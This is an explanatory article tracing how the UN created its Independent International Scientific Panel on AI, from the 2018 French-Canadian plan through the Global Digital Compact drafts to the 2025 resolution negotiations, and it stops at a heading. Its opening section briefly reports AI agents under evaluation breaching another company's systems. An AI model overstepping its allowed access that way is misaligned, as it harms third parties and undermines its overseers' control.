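# The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI: Origins and Mandate

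## How the idea of a UN scientific panel on AI arose

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) is a group of 40 experts who review published research on artificial intelligence for the 193 member states of the United Nations. The UN General Assembly created it on 26 August 2025 by resolution 79/325. Members serve in their personal capacity, not as representatives of governments or employers. Their first term runs from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN meetings. Their main task is to write a yearly report on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and present it at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue), a yearly UN meeting of governments and other stakeholders. They may also write thematic briefs, which are shorter papers on single subjects. The Panel does not cover military AI and has no power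 to regulate. The UN's FAQ on the Panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", meaning that members provide evidence relevant to policy choices without recommending one.

The Panel released its first publication, a preliminary report, on 1 July 2026, days before the Dialogue first met in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Its second, a thematic brief, followed on 21 September. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief covered an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

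| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposes an advisory body on AI |
| 26 October 2023 | Guterres convenes the High-Level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) |
| 21 December 2023 | The Advisory Body publishes its interim report |
| 1 April 2024 | A scientific panel on AI appears in the first draft of the Global Digital Compact (the Compact) |
| September 2024 | The Advisory Body recommends a panel in its final report |
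| 22 September 2024 | World leaders adopt the Pact for the Future; the Compact, one of its annexes, promises the Panel and the Dialogue |
| 26 August 2025 | The Assembly creates both by resolution 79/325 |
| 25 September to 31 October 2025 | An open call for members draws over 2,600 applications |
| 4 February 2026 | Guterres recommends 40 candidates |
| 12 February 2026 | The Assembly appoints them in a recorded vote |
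| 3 March 2026 | The Panel meets and elects Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs |
| 1 July 2026 | The Panel releases its preliminary report |
| 6–7 July 2026 | The Dialogue holds its first session in Geneva |
| 21 September 2026 | The Panel releases its first thematic brief |

As of December 2026 the next fixed dates fall in 2027, when the Dialogue meets in New York and the Assembly reviews the Compact.

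### What a resolution can do, and how states write one

The General Assembly can pass resolutions that create UN bodies, set their tasks and tell the Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, to support them. Unlike a treaty, which binds the states that ratify it, a resolution only makes recommendations to governments, except on a few matters such as the UN budget. Resolution 79/325 therefore makes the Panel an official UN body but leaves every state free to ignore what the Panel's members write.

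The General Assembly passed resolution 79/325 by consensus and appointed the Panel's members by recorded vote. Most resolutions pass by consensus, which the UN also calls adoption without a vote and which means that no state objects when the chair asks. Consensus does not require full support, since a delegation that dislikes much of the text can stay silent and then have its complaints recorded in the minutes. Any state may request a recorded vote instead, and the UN then publishes each state's position.

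The real bargaining comes earlier. The President of the General Assembly names two ambassadors, usually one from a richer and one from a poorer country, as co-facilitators. They consult, write a first text known as the zero draft, take comments from delegations at meetings known as readings, and issue revisions (Rev1, Rev2 and so on) until they have a text that no state will block. Near the end they may put a draft "under silence", meaning it counts as agreed unless a delegation objects before a deadline. Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, a running record of the talks on the Compact, lists sessions on eight topics between March and June 2023, an issues paper that September, an outline in February 2024 and a zero draft on 1 April, with readings on 5 April, 2 May and 16 May. When a phrase drops out between two drafts, some delegation has probably objected to it, though the drafts don't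 show which.

The Panel is also a science-policy body, in which experts review the research on a subject that divides governments and report what scientists know, how certain they are and where they disagree. Governments then decide what to do. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for the Group of 77 and China (a bloc of 134 developing countries), writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists lose credibility if governments steer them, but that policymakers may find the results irrelevant if governments have no part in the work.

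### The French-Canadian panel of 2018

Canada and France tried to build something similar outside the UN five years before the Advisory Body existed. On 7 June 2018 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau and President Emmanuel Macron called for an "international study group" on AI. They wanted it to become a global point of reference for research results and good practice, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). By December the study group had become the International Panel on AI, and Trudeau and French and Canadian ministers announced its mandate at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The new name echoed the IPCC's, but the mandate was looser. As published by the Prime Minister of Canada, it was to "facilitate international collaboration"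 among scientists, industry, civil society, international organisations and governments.

The plan then grew to include a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and a yearly conference of experts. France and Canada planned to launch the panel at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019, according to Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI*. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), published in *Nature* that same month, urged support for the group and protection from undue influence. Nearly the same concern about influence arose when states negotiated the UN panel.

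The Global Partnership on AI started work in June 2020. Its founders were fourteen states and the European Union, and included neither China nor any African country. In a statement quoted in Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches*, they said they wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Bengio, now co-chair of the UN Panel, co-chaired the partnership's working group on responsible AI. Montreal hosted the first summit online that December. Darpan Magazine's *PM warns of dangers of unchecked AI* traces the partnership back to the 2018 plan. The plan therefore led to an organisation, but not to a regular scientific assessment for all governments. In December 2023, the Advisory Body wrote that no authoritative institution did that job.

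### 2023: an "IPCC for AI"

The idea returned after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, this time with explicit comparisons to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that AI needed a body like the IPCC. A month later Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued in the *Financial Times* for an international panel on AI safety. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, cited the IPCC when he proposed the expert group whose work became the International AI Safety Report.

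Guterres first proposed an advisory body on AI in a 2020 plan for digital cooperation, and he proposed it again in a policy brief in May 2023. His office called for candidates that August and received more than 1,800 nominations from 128 countries, according to slides by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. Guterres convened the group on 26 October for twelve months, with 39 members from 33 countries, according to the United Nations. The members came from government, business, universities and civil society, and Carme Artigas and James Manyika were the co-chairs. The terms of reference asked the group for two reports, but not for a proposal for a scientific panel. The second report could recommend the "functions, form, and timelines" of a new international agency for AI.

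### The interim report

The members published their *UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body Interim Report* (2023) on 21 December, eight weeks after they first met. The report described a "global governance deficit" in which a few companies in even fewer states controlled the technology and received most of the benefits, the harms fell unevenly, and many communities, above all in the Global South, had no part in the discussion.

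The UN AI Advisory Body declined to propose institutions at this stage and instead listed seven functions that somebody ought to perform. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) presented this list as the central piece of the body's report. The functions ran from softest to hardest, starting with regular assessment of where AI was heading. An independent, expert-led process "similar to the IPCC" would inform policymakers "say every six months". It would include arrangements with companies for access to information and produce shared risk assessments. The members added that their own group was "in a way" the start of such a process.

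In a table of fifteen subfunctions, the members said they thought the UN or others could set up scientific assessment, horizon scanning and risk classification within six to twelve months, compared with 36 months for enforcement or for monitoring and verification. The entry labelled "scientific assessment" describes a half-yearly review of AI policies rather than of the science. Under risk classification, experts would have graded existing and upcoming AI models from "untenable" down to low or no risk.

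In a written reply to the Advisory Body in 2024, the US government called any new panel, fund or mechanism premature. It preferred to strengthen existing agencies, with the Food and Agriculture Organization looking at AI in food security and the World Meteorological Organization at AI in forecasting. It also argued that the IPCC succeeded because climate scientists already had a good deal of evidence and agreement to work from, whereas AI researchers disagree even about what kind of evidence would support a claim about future systems. A scientific panel's findings on AI would therefore, it said, reflect "the particular intuitions of the selected experts".

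This is a good argument against asking a panel for one agreed forecast. It is weaker against a panel whose members describe the disagreement and say which claims have evidence behind them, because governments can use that information even when the answer is "nobody knows yet". But the last part of the American point still holds: the choice of members matters more when a field is less settled.

The Americans also asked that nobody treat the final report as a recommendation for action in upcoming UN negotiations. The Compact's co-facilitators, the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia, proposed an International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual global dialogue before that report came out, in their zero draft of 1 April 2024, according to Digital Watch. The panel was therefore part of the negotiations five months before the Advisory Body's recommendation appeared, and the recommendation mostly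 supplied a detailed design for it. The usual account, in which states took up the panel after the Advisory Body recommended it, has the order slightly wrong.

### *Governing AI for Humanity*

*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, came out in September after more than 50 consultations. It now divided the governance deficit into gaps of representation, coordination and implementation. To measure the representation gap, it counted how many of seven AI initiatives from outside the UN each state had joined, including the OECD's 2019 principles and the Global Partnership's 2022 declaration. Seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Only G7 countries could have joined all seven, because one was a statement by G7 ministers, but that does not explain why so many countries had joined none. Those 118 included 48 of Africa's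 54 states and 44 of the 54 in the Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the Western group.

They found poor coordination, with UN agencies and outside initiatives working on AI without a common strategy, and poor implementation, with commitments lacking the money and accountability needed to carry them out. The case for a panel rested on another problem, unequal access to information. Fundamental AI research had moved into private companies, partly because of the cost of computing power, and officials in most countries could not easily tell hype from reality.

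The first of the report's seven recommendations was an independent scientific panel with three kinds of output:

- an annual report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties, marking where scientists agree and where they need more research
- quarterly digests on areas where AI could help with the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030
- ad hoc reports on emerging issues, in particular new risks or serious gaps in governance

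The Advisory Body's plan would require at least five publications a year from unpaid volunteers who would meet online and perhaps twice a year in person, which looks optimistic. It suggested starting with 30 to 50 members, some nominated by governments and others self-nominated, for an initial three to five years. A steering committee would set the research agenda and oversee resources. Staff would come from a new AI office in the UN Secretariat and from agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, but the panel would remain independent in its findings and conclusions. It would not necessarily do its own research. The Advisory Body named the IPCC as a precedent but advised against copying it directly.

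The new design left out two ideas from the interim report: an arrangement for getting information from companies, and the grading of individual models. A panel designed this way would rely largely on what others chose to publish, which is a limitation because the leading AI developers keep a lot of information private.

As well as the panel, the Advisory Body proposed a policy dialogue twice a year alongside existing UN meetings. One session might focus more on opportunities and the other more on risks. Governments would compare their rules, companies and civil society would contribute, and states could voluntarily report AI incidents that had overwhelmed their own agencies. Participants would discuss the panel's reports "as appropriate". The model for pairing the panel with the dialogue was the IPCC's relationship with the UN climate conference, in which scientists supply a common set of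 facts and governments negotiate.

The members did not recommend creating the agency mentioned in the terms of reference. They had not found a convincing case in their consultations for a body with powers to monitor, verify and enforce, and governments showed little interest in an expensive new organisation. They named developments that might change this conclusion, such as the prospect of AI systems that nobody could control or contain. Until then, they argued, continued scientific assessment and dialogue would keep the world from being taken by surprise. The panel was partly an interim measure, cheap enough for states to accept and useful if they later wanted something stronger.

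### From the Secretary-General's group to the Assembly's body

Guterres set up the Advisory Body and picked its members. Donors paid for it, and its reports were advice to him. A Secretary-General can create such a group quickly and without a vote, but governments can easily disregard it because they never agreed to its mandate. The body finished its work in 2024.

States negotiated the Panel's tasks themselves, and the Assembly appoints its members, though from a list that the Secretary-General draws up. The United Nations calls the Panel a "standing" mechanism, in contrast to the "time-bound" Advisory Body. The Advisory Body had proposed something closer to the older arrangement, in which any extension of the panel's life would have depended on a review by the Secretary-General. Under resolution 79/325, the Panel does not depend on one official's interest in AI. When Guterres leaves office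 on 31 December 2026, the members will have more than two years left in their term.

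## The 2024 Pact for the Future and Global Digital Compact

Governments first promised to create the Panel in the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1 on 22 September 2024. The Pact is a political agreement listing 56 actions on subjects including nuclear disarmament, development finance and the membership of the Security Council. It has two annexes, a Declaration on Future Generations and the Global Digital Compact. The Compact covers digital technology, including internet access, human rights online and data governance. The promise to create the Panel is in one sub-paragraph under the last of the Compact's five objectives, which concerns AI.

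Guterres proposed a global digital compact in 2021, according to Digital Watch, and the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden became its first co-facilitators in October 2022. Zambia had replaced Rwanda by the time there was a draft. Anna Karin Eneström of Sweden and Chola Milambo of Zambia were then in charge of the text, according to IISD (2024). The United Nations explained beforehand that states would annex the Compact to the Pact only if they could agree on it. Close observers feared until very late that states would not agree, according to Tech Policy Press' *Reactions to the Adoption of the UN Global Digital Compact*.

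### The drafts of April to June 2024

The co-facilitators wrote six versions of the Compact between 1 April and 6 September 2024. The table leaves out the last two, whose wording on the Panel and the Dialogue probably already matched the adopted text.

| Version | The Panel | The Dialogue | Money for AI in developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | AI; reports every six months | Yearly, with experts from inside and outside government | Global Fund, target of 100 million dollars |
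| Rev1, 15 May | AI and emerging technologies; reports at no set interval | Yearly "contact group" of government experts | Global Fund, initial 100 million dollars |
| Rev2, 26 June | AI; yearly reports | Yearly, among member states | Global Fund, no figure |
| Rev3, 11 July | AI; no mention of reports | Governments and stakeholders, no set interval | "Innovative financing options" |
| Adopted text, 22 September | AI; no mention of reports | Governments and stakeholders, no set interval | "Innovative voluntary financing options" |

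The zero draft gave the Panel its longest list of tasks. Under paragraph 49, which Digital Watch reproduces, members would report every six months and provide early warning "as necessary", drawing on national and regional horizon scanning (organised searches for developments that may matter later). They would also support common methods for assessing AI, shared definitions and taxonomies, and academic research partnerships. The work on methods and definitions could have mattered a lot, since governments that test a model in different ways can't easily compare their results. It would also have taken the Panel somewhat beyond reviewing research and towards setting standards.

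The Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open internet, objected to part of this within the month. Its *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft Matrix* (2024) asked the co-facilitators to remove "emerging technologies" from the heading because every paragraph below it was about AI. It also asked that any definitions cover only AI systems, not the internet's infrastructure or governance.

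In Rev1, the co-facilitators renamed the body the International Scientific Panel on AI and Emerging Technologies, kept the work on methods and definitions, and added "mitigation measures", or ways of reducing risk, according to the text on Digital Watch. They removed the six-month interval, the early warning and the research partnerships. IISD reported that the co-facilitators, Eneström and Milambo, told delegations in a letter that the revision drew on states' spoken and written comments, including those made at the reading of 2 and 3 May. The addition of emerging technologies therefore probably came from one or more delegations.

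The Dialogue changed more than the Panel did. The zero draft proposed a yearly meeting of experts from civil society, universities, companies and government AI safety institutes. Rev1 replaced this with an International Contact Group on AI Governance, made up of the government officials responsible for AI safety and governance. Everyone else would support the group from outside, for example through AI for Good, a yearly summit run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU).

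Six weeks later, the co-facilitators reversed much of this in Rev2. According to Digital Watch's *Second revision of the Global Digital Compact made available* (2024), they limited the Panel to AI again, restored the Dialogue in place of the contact group, and deleted the work on methods, definitions and mitigation. Two of these changes were close to what the Internet Society had requested, but this is weak evidence that its requests caused them, because the co-facilitators had passed over the same requests in May. The comments states made during their section-by-section review of Rev1 in June are a more likely explanation.

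Rev2 also contained the first reference to "balanced geographic representation" on the Panel, and it called for one report a year. Members would help to identify gaps in knowledge and "areas of emerging opportunities and challenges", according to the copy on the website of RIPE NCC, a European internet registry. The Dialogue was now a meeting of member states that would draw on the Panel's reports and contributions from other groups.

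Rev1 would have had states promise to promote "scientific consensus" on AI. In a smaller edit, the co-facilitators changed this to "scientific understanding" in Rev2. In hindsight the change was a good one, because a panel charged with promoting consensus has a reason to play down disagreement. The new wording partly addresses the American objection about disagreement among AI researchers, though no available record shows that the objection prompted the edit.

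### Rev3 and the broken silence

The co-facilitators circulated Rev3 on 12 July and gave governments 72 hours to object, according to the Internet Society's *Global Digital Compact Rev.3* (2024). They did not publish the draft, but a leaked copy, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), shows that they had cut the Panel's clause to a single sentence, removing its reports and its work on knowledge gaps. States would now establish the Panel "within the United Nations" instead of "under the auspices of the UN", as in earlier drafts. The Dialogue again included outside participants but was no longer yearly, and it "could be informed" by the Panel's work, where in Rev2 it "would be".

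In *Error 404-Global Digital Compact Not Found*, Surasky (2024) compared the two drafts clause by clause and concluded that each of these changes removed precision or scope and would make the promises harder to carry out. That describes the text fairly, but the vaguer or narrower clauses were also easier to pass, and they left states free to restore the detail later.

This version also failed. By 16 July the European Union, the Group of 77, the United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and others had broken the silence and reopened paragraphs including those on AI, according to Surasky. Three days later, civil society groups complained in ECNL's *Civil Society Joint Brief on the UN Global Digital Compact* (2024) that they had worked on the Compact for two years and that this draft, unlike the earlier ones, was not public. The talks had been closed to all but member states that month,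 according to DNSRF's *Global Digital Compact revision 4* (2024). As a result, the public record of reasons is thinnest for the weeks when the clause took almost its final form.

Surasky describes the United States and China as opposed on how AI should develop, and both as at odds with the European Union, which was more willing to restrict the technology. Developing countries wanted states to treat AI as a global good, and the Group of 77 was itself divided. These are general positions, and they don't show which government wanted which wording about the Panel. The governments probably dropped the details because they were too far apart to settle them by September, but this is an inference. Israel Rosas of the Internet Society took a similar view of the next draft as a whole, writing on an internet governance mailing list that "kicking the can down the road seems the best compromise for now."

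The next draft, Rev4, came out on 27 August after consultations on the disputed passages, again under the silence procedure. It still included the Panel and the Dialogue, Alexander (2024) told the same mailing list. India, Eritrea, Iran and Russia were among the countries that broke the silence this time, and they mainly criticised the references to human rights and the condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). DENIC does not mention AI among the complaints.

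The co-facilitators sent a last version, dated 6 September, to the President of the General Assembly. Justin Fair, a US State Department official, wrote in the thread *Latest on GDC*, which began with Alexander (2024), that only two paragraphs had changed since Rev4. Another member of the list said these were the paragraph on shutdowns and one that differed by a single word. Fair added that most delegations did not want to reopen the Compact and were busy with the Pact. If only those paragraphs changed, states had settled the Panel's clause by late August, almost four weeks before they adopted it. Two differences between Rev3 and the adopted text probably date from Rev4. "Independent" became part of the Panel's name, and the co-facilitators deleted the words that linked the Panel's work to the Dialogue.

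### The adoption of the Pact

When world leaders met in New York on 22 September for the Summit of the Future, the outcome was so uncertain that Guterres had three speeches ready, one for approval, one for rejection and one in case the result was unclear, according to ABC News' *At the UN, world leaders try to lay out a vision for*. Russia then proposed an amendment, co-sponsored by Iran, Syria, Venezuela, Belarus, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to the United Nations (2024), it would have added text on non-intervention in matters of national sovereignty and on the primacy of talks between governments, in effect playing down the role of civil society and business.

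Russia's stated objection was to the negotiating process. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergey Vershinin, said countries unhappy with the text had not had the chance to negotiate further, DW reported. Civil society groups had also complained that summer that the talks were too closed, although they wanted a larger role for people outside government and Russia wanted a smaller one.

The Republic of Congo, speaking for Africa's 54 states, answered with a motion to take no action, which disposes of a proposal without a vote on its content. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Russia, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua, North Korea, Sudan and Syria voted against it, and China abstained. Assembly President Philémon Yang then put the Pact to the Assembly, which adopted it and both annexes by consensus. Russia said it stood apart from that consensus.

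No state voted on the Pact, the Compact or the Panel that day, but news reports have muddled the count. 1lurer (2024), for instance, names the seven as countries that voted against adopting the Pact. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 22 September 2024* (2024) gives the 143 as votes against the amendment, though it mentions the no-action motion further down. The accounts of the amendment do not mention AI, so it would be wrong to read the seven votes as opposition to a scientific panel.

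Guterres told the summit that the Compact contained the "first truly universal agreement" on the international governance of AI. "Universal" is roughly accurate, with the Russian reservation, but it describes the breadth of support rather than how much states had agreed to.

### The Global Fund for AI

The largest loss between the zero draft in April and the final text in September was funding. In the zero draft, the co-facilitators asked the Secretary-General to set up a Global Fund for AI and Emerging Technologies for Sustainable Development. The fund would have paid for data sets, computing power, training and AI applications for development, but the Panel was not among the listed uses. The co-facilitators set a target of 100 million dollars at launch in 2025, all from voluntary contributions by governments, companies and philanthropists. Rev1 changed the "target" to an "initial amount",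 which was, if anything, firmer.

Rev2 no longer included the sum or the launch date. The Secretary-General would still establish a fund, but would start by consulting possible donors and would report within twelve months. Rev3 no longer included the fund, and states merely invited the Secretary-General to develop "innovative financing options" for the Assembly to consider. Surasky calls this a "timid invitation".

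States strengthened the wording on the fund slightly before September. Rev3 had invited the Secretary-General to develop financing options, and in paragraph 63 of the adopted text states request them. They also ask him to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendations on a global fund, and specify that the financing must be voluntary and complement existing UN funding. The fund therefore remained an idea to be studied, with no amount set and no commitment to create it.

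The sources do not identify who objected. The obvious guess is that likely donors were reluctant, since even voluntary funds create pressure to pay. Developing countries were disappointed with the wider result. Uganda's prime minister, Robinah Nabbanja, speaking for the Group of 77 at the summit, said the bloc regretted that the Pact did not set out what developed countries should do to close the gap with developing ones, ABC News reported.

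### Paragraph 56

In the text that ITU reproduces, paragraph 56(a) of the Compact commits states to establish the Panel "within the United Nations". The wording until Rev2 was "under the auspices of the UN", which could have covered a body that the UN sponsored but someone else ran. The adopted phrase makes that reading hard to argue. It also makes the General Assembly a natural choice to write the Panel's rules, although the paragraph does not specify where within the UN the Panel belongs.

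The Panel is to be "multidisciplinary" and "independent". In drafts up to Rev2, both words described the assessments, and from Rev3 they described the body. The change could matter because experts can write an independent assessment inside an organisation that answers to governments, whereas an independent body implies some protection for its members. The Compact contains no such protection. It does not specify whether members must be independent of governments, AI companies or both, and it has no rule on conflicts of interest. It also does not specify which disciplines the members should come from.

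"Balanced geographic representation" is similarly loose. It rules out a panel drawn mostly from the few countries that build advanced AI, which developing countries had good reason to oppose. But balance could mean equal numbers from each UN regional group, or numbers proportional to each group's count of states or its population, and these would produce quite different panels. Paragraph 56 has no equivalent phrase on gender balance.

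The members are to promote scientific understanding through "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments". The zero draft included opportunities, Rev2 removed them from the assessments, and Rev3 restored them. Restoring them suits governments that care more about how AI could help health or farming than about the hazards of the most advanced systems. It also means the Panel would neglect part of its job if it wrote only about dangers.

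Finally, members are to draw on "existing national, regional and international initiatives and research networks". Rev2 mentioned only national and regional horizon scanning and research networks. The wider wording lets members use international work such as the International AI Safety Report, and it suggests that they would review evidence gathered by others. According to DNSRF, the internet community complained at all four public consultations about new UN processes that duplicate old ones. The change may also reflect that complaint, though this is an inference. The phrase gives members no right to obtain information from companies.

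In paragraph 4, states also limit the whole Compact to "the non-military domain". Those words appeared in scattered passages of Rev2, including one on AI systems, and in Rev3 the co-facilitators replaced them with a single statement near the start. According to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation, states clashed over military use, among other subjects. Kiki Fong Lim, a member of the mailing list that Alexander used, asked in August whether national security or military intelligence work would count as military. The question is reasonable for AI, since hospitals and armies can use the same model.

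### What the Compact left for 2025

When states adopted the Compact, they had not decided how many members the Panel would have, who would choose them, how long they would serve or who would pay for their staff. They also had not decided whether governments would approve the findings before publication, as they do with the IPCC's summaries for policymakers. Paragraph 56 doesn't require a report, so members could in principle carry out assessments without publishing anything on a schedule. The Panel's yearly report comes from a later decision. Under 56(b), the Dialogue involves "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" and takes place in the margins of existing UN meetings, with no set frequency and no duty to hear from the Panel.

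States left these questions to a new negotiation. In paragraph 57, they ask the President of the General Assembly to appoint two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, during the 79th session (September 2024 to September 2025). The pair would identify the terms of reference "through an intergovernmental process" and consult other groups. The zero draft had only required the co-facilitators to draft the terms in consultation with stakeholders. Under the adopted wording, governments negotiate the terms, while scientists, companies and campaigners advise.

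Paragraph 57 specifies the session for appointing the co-facilitators but sets no deadline for finishing the terms. The UN General Assembly adopted the terms on 26 August 2025, in the last weeks of that session, in a resolution that opens by recalling the Pact and the Compact.

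## The negotiations of January to August 2025

On 8 November 2024, Assembly President Philémon Yang appointed Maritza Chan Valverde, Costa Rica's ambassador to the UN, and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, Spain's ambassador, to co-facilitate this second negotiation. In December, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2024) invited delegations to give their first views on the Panel and the Dialogue at a meeting on 17 January 2025. The Assembly was due to adopt the terms before its session ended in September, according to *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in consultations* (Spanish Foreign Ministry, 2025).

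The calendar in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) lists twelve meetings with states and two with outside groups between January and June. It lists none after 11 June, although the co-facilitators issued three more drafts after that date. Delegations must have settled the last points out of public view, and the drafts are the best evidence of what they argued about.

Most of the argument concerned how much say governments should have over the Panel. The Group of 77 and China wanted states to have a large part in nominating members, and they wanted a forum where governments could discuss the members' work. The European Union and the United Kingdom wanted scientists to work independently of governments. The co-facilitators changed the rules for choosing members in every draft, and the version that states adopted gave each side some of what it wanted.

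### The Elements Paper and the zero draft

On 28 February the co-facilitators summarised the consultations so far in the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), a three-page outline with no draft resolution text. It proposed that a selection committee oversee open nominations, but did not specify who would sit on the committee. Panel members would report at least once a year, before each Dialogue, and could add shorter briefs. They would also give early warnings about fast-moving technologies and start research on gaps in capacity building (the UN's term for helping countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions they need). The Dialogue's outputs would be non-binding.

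The zero draft followed on 19 March and was much more specific. ICC, the International Chamber of Commerce, reproduced its wording paragraph by paragraph in a written response. The co-facilitators proposed to split the Panel into two committees:

- an Expert Committee of 20, appointed by the Secretary-General from candidates whom states, other interested groups and networks of AI experts had nominated
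- an Advisory Committee of 40, elected by the General Assembly, with equal numbers from each of the UN's regional groups

Each of the five regional groups would have had eight seats on the Advisory Committee, although the African group has almost twice as many states as the Western group. Members of both committees would have served for three years and could have served a second term. The first Expert Committee would have served only two years, so that the two committees' terms would not end at the same time.

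The Assembly would therefore have elected two-thirds of the Panel's 60 members, but the other third would have held nearly all the authority. The Expert Committee would choose the research areas, set up working groups, assign members of both committees to them and oversee the Panel's publications. The Advisory Committee's stated role was to "contribute". The Secretary-General would also pick the two chairs from the Expert Committee. This looks like an attempt to give governments seats without giving them control. Its obvious weakness was that the text did not make clear what the 40 elected members were meant to do.

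### Submissions from business and civil society

The UN collected written comments from outside groups in February, before there was a draft. The co-facilitators held an information session on the zero draft on 2 April, and several organisations sent detailed responses to the draft.

In ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), seven civil society groups and three academics objected to the zero draft's "government-centric approach". They feared that the Advisory Committee, whose role was undefined, could "mediate or neutralise" the experts' findings. They also doubted that good experts would work unpaid for a panel that was not truly independent. They wanted safeguards against "corporate capture" and asked that members disclose their interests throughout their terms, not only at nomination as the draft required.

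The business groups shared the worry about governments. CCIA, a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, asked for clear ways to prevent political interference in the Panel's work. It also considered it essential that the Panel include representatives from industry. ICC made a similar request, arguing that much of the expertise on AI is in private companies. That is true, and a panel with nobody who had worked on advanced systems would be weak. But "representatives" is the wrong word for such people, because members would serve in their personal capacity rather than on behalf of an industry, a rule ICC welcomed.

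ICC asked the co-facilitators to make clear that Panel members would not do new research, and to explain what "model biases" meant, which members were to identify under the zero draft. It suggested that the Panel compile information from bodies such as the OECD and the AI safety institutes. CCIA likewise added "building on existing research" to the draft in two places. While states were still discussing the zero draft, an academic paper, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025), set out a separate design for the Panel.

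Business and civil society also both disliked the description of the Dialogue as "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder", which ICC thought might lead to separate meetings for governments and everyone else. ICC preferred non-binding outcomes so that participants could exchange experience rather than haggle over wording. The civil society groups likewise did not want governments to use the Dialogue to negotiate further AI regulation. They also asked the co-facilitators to move the first session, planned for New York that September, to a place such as Geneva that would be safer and easier to reach for campaigners from developing countries.

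Outside groups got a fair amount of what they asked for. By June, the draft no longer included the second committee or "model biases". Members were to review existing research, and disclosure would continue after their appointment. The draft described the Dialogue in the Compact's words, "Governments and all relevant stakeholders", as ICC had recommended, and its first full session was to be in Geneva. But delegations may have wanted all of this for their own reasons.

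Other requests failed. The civil society letter complained that the zero draft mentioned human rights only once. Resolution 79/325 also mentions them once, as a topic for the Dialogue, and gives no role to the UN's human rights office, although the letter had asked for one. It does not mention intellectual property, which ICC had wanted both the Panel and the Dialogue to consider. CCIA had asked that the Dialogue promote interoperability "to facilitate cross-border access to AI services". The resolution lists interoperability of governance approaches, which is about making countries' rules compatible and does not directly concern market access.

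### Rev1 and the Plenary on AI

After five readings, the co-facilitators replaced the two committees with a single Panel of 40 in Rev1, dated 15 May. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a 20-person Independent Appointment Committee would choose the Panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of the committee, and states would nominate and elect the other half through a new body, the Plenary on AI.

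The Plenary was the most important addition. It would have been a subsidiary of the General Assembly that met twice a year, received progress reports from the Panel, discussed them and gave members its input. It would also have decided when and where the Dialogue met. In years when the Dialogue met in New York, its co-chairs would have consulted on a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. Since the sessions were to rotate between Geneva and New York, the Assembly would have had a declaration to adopt roughly every two years.

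Rev1 was probably the draft closest to the position of the Group of 77 and China. When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August, Iran's delegate listed the priorities that the bloc had put forward in a letter. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly* (2025), an automatic transcript of the meeting, the bloc wanted a plenary through which governments could engage with the Panel, a central role for states in nominations, a negotiated outcome from the Dialogue every two years, and fellowships to help developing countries take part. Rev1 included a version of the first three.

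The bloc had some good arguments. Oweke, its former negotiator, points out in his Council on Foreign Relations article that the IPCC and IPBES, a similar panel on biodiversity, each have a plenary of all member states that decides the rules of procedure. A country with few AI researchers of its own may also have no other way to get its problems onto the agenda.

The opposing argument is that a government that helps elect the selectors, and then comments on the members' work twice a year, has many chances to reward agreeable scientists and discourage awkward subjects. That risk is real, but it was smaller under Rev1 than under the IPCC's rules. States would have elected half of the selectors and none of the members, and CADE's summary mentions no power to approve reports. The practical objection seems somewhat stronger, because 20 people would have had to agree on 40 names and 193 delegations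 would have had another standing body to attend.

These informal consultations left no official record of who asked for what, so the evidence of what the richer states wanted comes mainly from their later statements. Denmark, speaking for the European Union at the adoption meeting, said the Panel's scientific independence had been a priority "since the beginning". The United Kingdom said members must act independently of governments and that selection should be open and based on merit. Neither state mentioned the Plenary, but both statements are hard to reconcile with it.

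### Rev2 and the objection of the Group of 77

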